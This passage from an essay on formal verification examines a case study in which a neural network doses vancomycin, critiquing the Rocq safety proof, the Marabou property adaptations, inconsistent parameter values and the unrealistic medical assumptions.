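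Both sides accept that a proof is only as good as its model, but they disagree about whether engineers can build good enough models. The answer probably depends on the setting. Engineers can often make a setting fit a model, for instance by covering reflective surfaces, closing a bridge in high wind or limiting the speeds at which an aircraft may use a system. They can also measure how quickly a car responds to steering and include the delay in the proof. They can't do any of this for an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody can bound people's reactions the way engineers can bound a sensor's error.

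The highway study, published after both papers, strengthens Dickson's case in one respect, because specialists found several contradictions between a specification and a simulator even in a task as narrow as driving in one lane. But they found them because they had written down an explicit model. A thousand simulations without a crash did not reveal that the network would almost always crash once other cars braked.

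## A second case: a neural network that doses a drug

In the second case study, Daggitt and colleagues (2026) describe a device in which a neural network chooses each dose of the antibiotic vancomycin for a hospital patient. They prove in Rocq that the drug's concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a safe limit. *Vancomycert*, a companion paper by an overlapping team (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026), explains that too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys and too little can leave the infection untreated. The case tests the combined argument on a system that changes continuously between doses and in which every earlier dose still has an effect.

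### The concentration after one dose

The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume V, which pharmacologists call one compartment. The drug enters the blood at a rate proportional to the amount not yet absorbed, with constant ka, and leaves at a rate proportional to its concentration, with constant ke. If the patient takes a dose D at time 0, the concentration at time t is

C(D, t) = D · ka / (V(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)).

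The formula needs ka and ke to differ, since it would otherwise divide by zero. The concentration starts at 0, rises while absorption outpaces elimination, and then falls. Setting its derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

t* = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke).

Substituting t* into the formula and simplifying gives a peak of (D/V) · e^(−ke·t*). Doubling the dose therefore doubles the peak.

The Rocq file that Vehicle exported for this study sets ka to 4.5, ke to 3.5, V to 10, the safe limit to 30 and the time between doses to 2, all without units. With these values, the peak comes after 0.25 time units and equals 0.0415 times the dose, so a dose of 100 gives a peak of 4.15.

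### The controller property

The network chooses a dose at regular intervals of length T. The model calculates the total concentration by adding C(D, t) for all doses so far, with t measured from the time of each dose. This sum is exact because elimination in the model is proportional to concentration, which makes the equations linear. Both papers call the sum an over-approximation because the body eliminates more drug when the concentration is higher, but the model already includes that effect. The proof is unaffected, but the sum gives no extra safety margin.

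The controller property ψ concerns a single decision. If the concentration is c, between 0 and the limit, then

c + (peak of the new dose) ≤ limit.

With the exported values, a patient with no vancomycin in the blood may receive a dose of up to about 723, and a patient with a concentration of 15 may receive up to half that. The exponentials in the formula for the peak depend only on ka and ke, so they are constants once the patient's values are fixed. The peak is then linear in the concentration and the dose, as Marabou requires.

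The property is conservative because it adds the new dose's peak to the old concentration as if the old drug stayed in the blood. Suppose c is 20, all the earlier drug has been absorbed, and the network gives the largest permitted dose, which would peak at 10 by itself. The old drug declines while the new dose is being absorbed, so the total peaks at about 21.4 rather than 30.

### The induction over doses

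The proof is an induction on the number of doses. After the first dose, the concentration is at most that dose's peak, which ψ keeps below the limit. For each further dose, there are two cases:

- **Up to the moment of the new dose.** The new dose has had no effect yet, so the total is the same as before, and the induction hypothesis covers it.
- **After the new dose.** Every earlier dose has passed its peak, so the earlier doses together contribute no more than c, the concentration at the moment of the decision. The new dose adds at most its peak, and ψ keeps the sum within the limit.

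In the second case, T must be at least t*, because otherwise the network could be given a low concentration while the last dose was still entering the blood. Suppose that, with the exported rates, a patient receives the largest first dose and the second decision comes only 0.05 time units later. The concentration is then 13.3, so ψ permits another dose with a peak of 16.7. The total concentration soon reaches about 46.

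Vehicle checks only that T is positive. The time t* may be irrational, so Daggitt and colleagues leave the comparison with T to Rocq. The exported interval of 2 is eight times as long as it needs to be.

The theorem differs from the device in two ways. First, its total omits any drug already in the blood at the start. If a patient starts at 25, that number determines the first dose, but the total includes only the device's own doses. A sensor would also measure what remained of the 25. Adding a term for the remainder, 25 · e^(−ke·t), would fix this. The term only decreases, so the second case of the induction would still work, provided the body had already absorbed the earlier drug.

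Second, the controller in the theorem is a single function of concentration. The real network also receives temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and the first two change during treatment. Sirman and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for safety, since ψ concerns only the concentration. Their conclusion is right, but it also depends on the specification requiring ψ for all permitted values of the other inputs. The induction uses ψ once per dose, so it would still work if the function changed between doses, but the printed theorem doesn't state this.

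### Why the proof is in Rocq

Agda's logic is strong enough for this proof, but its libraries lack the necessary mathematics. According to Daggitt and colleagues, the Agda standard library contains no theory of differential equations, and Vehicle has to export real numbers to Agda as rationals. Rationals are enough for the car, whose model only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants. They are not enough for the drug, because if the rates are rational, C(D, t) is irrational at every rational time after a dose. An Agda user would first have to construct the real numbers, define exponentials and logarithms, and prove the rules of differentiation.

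The MathComp Analysis library gives Rocq users all this. A second library, CoqInterval, proves numerical bounds on expressions containing exponentials. The finished proof is about 1,200 lines long and uses about 200 different library definitions and lemmas. The researchers still had to prove one missing fact, that the maximum of two continuous, differentiable functions is differentiable wherever the two differ. They needed it because the model takes the maximum of 0 and each dose's formula, which would otherwise give negative concentrations before the dose. MathComp Analysis now includes their proof.

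Isabelle/HOL already has most of the necessary lemmas. Imandra has real numbers, but its standard libraries lack exponentials, limits and derivatives.

An Agda user could still carry out the induction, because it relies on only two facts about C: a dose never raises the concentration by more than its stated peak, and the dose's contribution does not rise after t*. The Agda proof could assume both facts about an unspecified function whose values lie in any suitably ordered number system. Someone would then have to prove the facts elsewhere and check by hand that they matched the Agda assumptions. Daggitt and colleagues instead moved the whole proof to Rocq, which took little extra work on the network side because Vehicle exports the same specification to both Agda and Rocq.

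### The network and its training

The network has five inputs, two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and one output. It has 9,089 weights and biases, and 193 ReLUs, one for each hidden unit and one for the output. It is far smaller than the car's controller but has more inputs. Marabou reported that the network satisfies the specification.

Sirman and colleagues generated the training data by simulating 50 patients for 24 days, using a simple rule to choose the dose every 12 hours. The network learned to imitate that rule. They did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, since they only wanted to show that a network could satisfy ψ.

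The safety proof does not depend on the data, because Marabou checks the finished network. But ψ limits only overdosing. A network that always gave a dose of 0.0005 would satisfy every property in the exported file and leave the infection untreated.

### The last hundredth below the limit

The theorem assumes ψ as stated above, but the exported file contains different properties. Daggitt and colleagues mention in a footnote that they had to adapt the specification because of Marabou's limitations with strict inequalities, and Sirman and colleagues explain the change. Marabou searches for counterexamples, and a counterexample to "at most 30" must be strictly greater than 30, which is a condition Marabou cannot handle. A counterexample to "less than 30" only has to be at least 30, so the researchers replaced ≤ with <.

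At a concentration of exactly 30, however, the stricter property would require a negative dose. They therefore treated the top 1% of the range separately:

| Concentration c | Property in the main text | Axiom in the exported file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29.7 | c + peak ≤ 30 | c + peak < 30 |
| 29.7 to 30 | c + peak ≤ 30 | dose < 0.001 |
| 0 to 30 | dose ≥ 0 | dose > 0 |

A dose just under 0.001 raises the concentration by at most about 0.00004. If the concentration is already 30, the axioms allow a total of about 30.00004, while the theorem's hypothesis allows no more than 30. The excess is medically irrelevant, but a network that satisfies the axioms cannot satisfy the hypothesis. At c = 30, the hypothesis requires a dose of exactly 0, and the last axiom requires a dose above 0. Anyone who assumed the axioms and the hypothesis about the same function in Rocq could therefore prove any statement,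 including a false one.

A cut-off resolves the conflict. The device gives no drug when the network's output is below 0.001, and otherwise gives the dose the network chose. When the total is near the limit, the dose is always 0, so the total cannot exceed 30. When the total is further below the limit, the dose is either 0 or one that the first axiom permits. The network with this cut-off satisfies ψ, so the theorem applies to it.

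Sirman and colleagues appear to intend this cut-off, since they write that anything below the threshold is "considered to be 0". They also write that their Rocq files prove that the adapted properties imply the original one. Neither paper includes that proof, so readers cannot tell from the published text whether the Rocq code has the cut-off. The device's software would also need it. Without it, the theorem would not apply exactly. The excess still could not build up at the exported rates, because less than 1% of a dose's peak remains when the next dose is due.

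Checking the proof cache would not reveal the conflict between the adapted properties and the theorem, because Marabou verified those properties.

### Parameter values as part of the claim

The specification leaves ka, ke, V, the limit and T open, and the user supplies them when running Vehicle. The verification command printed by Daggitt and colleagues sets ka to 3.5 and ke to 4.5, but the exported file has ka as 4.5 and ke as 3.5.

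This may be only a typing error. Vehicle stores the parameter values in the cache and exports from it, so the printed command should have produced a file with 3.5 and 4.5. The file may also come from a different run. It is internally consistent, because its approximations of the two exponentials match its own rates.

The order of the two rates matters, however. With the command's rates, a dose peaks at 0.0323 times its size instead of 0.0415. Marabou could then verify a network that gives a first dose of 930, and a patient with the file's rates would reach 38.6. The Rocq theorem holds for any two different positive rates, so it would not reveal the problem. The statement "This network satisfies ψ" is therefore incomplete without the parameter values, which a hash of the network file does not identify.

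Vehicle cannot represent the irrational exponentials, so the user supplies a lower and an upper bound for each, which need the same care. In the exported file, e^(−ke·t*) lies between 0.4149 and 0.4150, and e^(−ka·t*) between 0.3227 and 0.3228. If someone combined these bounds with the command's rates, the calculated peak would be negative, and ψ would approve a dose of any size over the first 99% of the range. Vehicle does not check the bounds, but Rocq proves them with CoqInterval, and that proof would fail for the wrong rates.

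The choice of bound also depends on which rate is larger. *Vancomycert* reverses the two cases in its explanation but gives them correctly in its specification.

The specification in *Vancomycert* subtracts a mean from each input and divides by a standard deviation before calling the network, but the exported file passes the inputs on unchanged. Either version could be right for a network trained on inputs in that form, but they cannot both describe the same use of the same network. A reader would need the cache, the network file and the specification from the Marabou run to find out which version was checked.

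The parameters can be chosen to cover the worst case among many patients. A dose cannot raise the concentration by more than D/V, whatever the rates, because some of the drug leaves the blood before the rest arrives. If Marabou checked c + D/V ≤ 30 with the smallest plausible volume, one result would cover every patient with at least that volume. The specification would no longer need the exponentials or their bounds. But the largest first dose would fall from 723 to 300, and T would still have to exceed the longest t* among the patients.

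### Medical assumptions

The proof assumes that the device knows ka, ke and V exactly and that they stay constant. *Buelga 2005 vancomycin*, from the nlmixr2 drug-modelling software project, documents a model in which clearance, the rate at which the body removes the drug, varies between patients by about 28% and volume by about 37%. If a patient's volume is 25% below the assumed value, a dose meant to peak at 30 peaks at 40. Sirman and colleagues adjusted the volume for age and weight in their simulations, but ψ uses a single value because the adjustment would make ψ non-linear.

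Elimination can also change during treatment. The product information published by the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, requires doctors to consider kidney function when they adjust intravenous doses. The network has no input for kidney function, and the model's ke is fixed. With the exported values, the concentration after the largest first dose would peak at almost 40 if ke fell by half. The D/V check would prevent this, because it does not depend on ke.

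How the drug is given is a more basic problem. The model describes a drug taken by mouth and absorbed into the blood, but according to the MHRA, oral vancomycin is for *Clostridium difficile* infection of the gut. Doctors give it intravenously for other severe infections. For a rapid injection, the formula would be simpler, with an immediate peak of D/V. Sirman and colleagues say the method applies to any oral drug, and many of those would fit the model better than vancomycin.

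The numbers in the exported file also don't describe a typical vancomycin patient. With ke at 3.5 and doses 2 time units apart, about ten half-lives pass between doses. The dosing calculator ClinCalc gives an example patient with a half-life of 15.7 hours and a dose every 12 hours, so 59% of the drug is still in the blood when the next dose is due. The main reason to want an unbounded-time guarantee is that the drug can accumulate over many doses, which hardly happens with the exported values. *Vancomycert* measures concentration in millimoles per litre. With the molecular weight of 1,449 listed by NCATS, a US research centre, a limit of 30 in that unit would be over 43 grams per litre, so the 30 must be in another unit or be a placeholder.

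Three further assumptions concern the device's use:

- **The concentration reading is exact.** The car's model allows for sensor error, but this one does not. If readings could be too low by up to s, ψ would have to require c + s + peak ≤ limit.
- **Each dose is given once and on time.** A late dose is harmless, since the induction only needs intervals of at least t*. If a patient with no drug in the blood received the largest first dose twice, the concentration would reach 60.
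- **The patient stays within the checked ranges.** These include temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white blood cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. If a fever reaches 40.5 °C, or the count drops to 7,000 as the infection clears, ψ no longer limits the dose.

The device's software could enforce the last condition by withholding the dose and alerting a doctor whenever a measurement is out of range. This would prevent overdosing, because the concentration cannot exceed the limit without new doses, but it would interrupt treatment for patients with the highest fevers.
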